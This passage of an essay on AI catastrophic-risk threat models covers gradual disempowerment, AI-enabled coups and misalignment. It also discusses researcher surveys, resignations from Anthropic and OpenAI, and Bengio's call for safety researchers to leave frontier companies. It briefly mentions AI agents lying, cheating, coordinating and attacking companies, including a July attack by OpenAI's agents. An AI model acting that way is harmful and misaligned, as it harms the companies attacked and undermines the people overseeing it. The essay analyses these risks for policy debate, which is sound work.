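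Retired people are another awkward case for the theory. Governments spend heavily on them even though most have stopped working. A defender could reply that pensioners vote, and that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. But if voting is the main reason for this spending, people might keep considerable influence after AI takes their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI for advice and a government that doesn't need its citizens finds it easier to ignore them.

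Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that people would fight back. He criticises these gradual scenarios for including feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it, as if society would reach catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects large political conflicts over AI, perhaps before it can do what people fear. The 2026 protests against data centres support his view, since many protesters were worried about much more than the buildings.

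Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion, and that countries that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. Jedlička is right that resistance makes the outcome less certain than the scenario suggests. But he shows only that people would probably resist, and they could still lose. New York's moratorium, for example, doesn't stop a company from building its data centre in another state.

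It is hard to say who would be responsible for such a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies dangers by the kind of agent that causes them, lists the agent for this one as "variable". An objection to a particular deployer would not address the danger, because replacing any one deployer would change very little.

| Threat model | Would perfectly obedient AI prevent it? | Main assumption about institutions |
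|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Yes | Companies race despite warnings, and governments act too late |
| AI-enabled coup | No; obedience makes it easier | Someone tries to seize power, and the remaining checks fail |
| Gradual disempowerment | Probably not | Institutions serve people largely because they need them |

A technical success can therefore reduce one danger and increase another. For example, a method that made AI obey its owner perfectly would ease worries about misalignment but give people who fear the owner more reason to worry.

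### What researchers say they worry about

Most AI researchers don't write threat models, but surveys have asked them whom they trust and what worries them. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. To shape AI in the public interest, they had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to work on military logistics, so their distrust of militaries didn't lead them to reject all military work.

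Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most respondents also thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about scenarios that an obedient AI could contribute to, including false information such as deepfakes (86%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%), and AI making economic inequality worse (71%).

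Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because AI agents have since become far more capable and some have attacked real companies. The Pew Research Center's newer survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that more than half of American AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and that more than half had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

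Surveys like these usually have separate questions about trust and danger, so readers can't tell how much a respondent's fear of AI depends on distrust of companies. A better survey would have respondents estimate the chance of a catastrophe if companies raced, the chance if they didn't, and the chance of a race. The three invented researchers would each give different answers.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

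Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation statement. In it, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

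*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide by themselves whether to develop such powerful AI.

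His claim that the companies are gambling with people's lives depends on superintelligence being dangerous. His complaint about racing concerns the companies' behavior, and a limit that bound all of them could resolve it. His complaint about who decides would remain even if a single careful company with a good safety record had no competitors. Resolving it would require giving governments or voters a real say in whether anyone builds superintelligence.

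Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon the next day, writing that "Jacob is correct here". He personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His estimate is a single total, like those of the invented researchers, so readers can't tell from it how much lower he thinks the risk would be without a race.

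Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that other important members of Anthropic's staff also endorsed the warning. Their support makes it hard to dismiss Coxon's fears as a former employee's grievance. It is less useful as evidence about the size of the risk, because colleagues who read the same research and talk every day may share the same mistakes.

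Benton, writing two weeks after he left Anthropic, said the problem was not "about one particular company". Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's, but he thought this was partly luck. He objects mainly to the competition between AI companies, and he responded by joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe their systems are.

In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned by early October and argued that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants. The comparison fits the view that a well-run company under strict rules could handle the technology. Someone who thinks alignment is unsolved might answer that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a frontier model, so good procedures would achieve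 less at an AI laboratory.

### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

Yoshua Bengio's case against the frontier companies begins with the technology. On 11 September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he described the year's incidents as part of a longer history of AI behaving in ways that nobody intended. Twelve days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he added a complaint about the companies, which admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions" and say they are locked in a race.

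On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and described this as motivated reasoning.

The advice is to leave these companies, not AI research. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. He apparently believes that researchers could build useful AI under other conditions, so his objection is at least partly to the companies and the race between them. A researcher who thought nobody could make advanced AI safe would have no reason to move to another laboratory.

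The usual argument for staying is that somebody else would do the work anyway. This argument is better for some jobs than others. If Coxon's successor is equally good at pretraining, Coxon's departure may hardly delay the next model, but there was also no need for him to stay. If Hubinger left, Anthropic might replace him with someone less worried about alignment, or do less alignment research.

Safety researchers at a company also have access they would lose by leaving. They can study a model before its release and warn managers about a fault. Their public statements carry more weight, as Hubinger's did, because they know which problems the company has and hasn't solved.

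Suppose safety staff could cut the risk in a race from 15% to 12%. By the estimates of the first invented researcher, who thinks a race is 80% likely, that would reduce the overall risk by 2.4 percentage points. By the second's estimates, it would reduce it by only 0.6 points. Campaigning that made a race 10 percentage points less likely would reduce the overall risk by 1.2 points on either researcher's figures. So the researcher who is more pessimistic about companies and governments may have the better reason to stay at a company, while the more optimistic one should consider leaving to campaign.

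The case for working on safety inside an AI company assumes that safety staff reduce the risk, which Bengio's supporters could dispute. A company can point to its safety team when a regulator asks whether it is behaving responsibly. Making a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the income pays for a more powerful one. Employees who believe they are doing good from inside have a financial incentive to believe it, though they may still be right.

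Another weakness of the argument about competitors is that staff at every company can use it. If Anthropic's researchers stay because of OpenAI, and OpenAI's stay because of Anthropic, both groups help keep the race going. Bengio's appeal to all of them at once makes sense as a response, because no company would get ahead if researchers left every company. But he can't make anyone follow his advice, and the researchers most likely to take it are those who worry most about safety, which would leave the companies with those who worry least.

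Benton's choice partly avoids this problem, because METR can examine frontier models without building them. It has already investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents. But an outside evaluator's findings depend on what the companies let it see.
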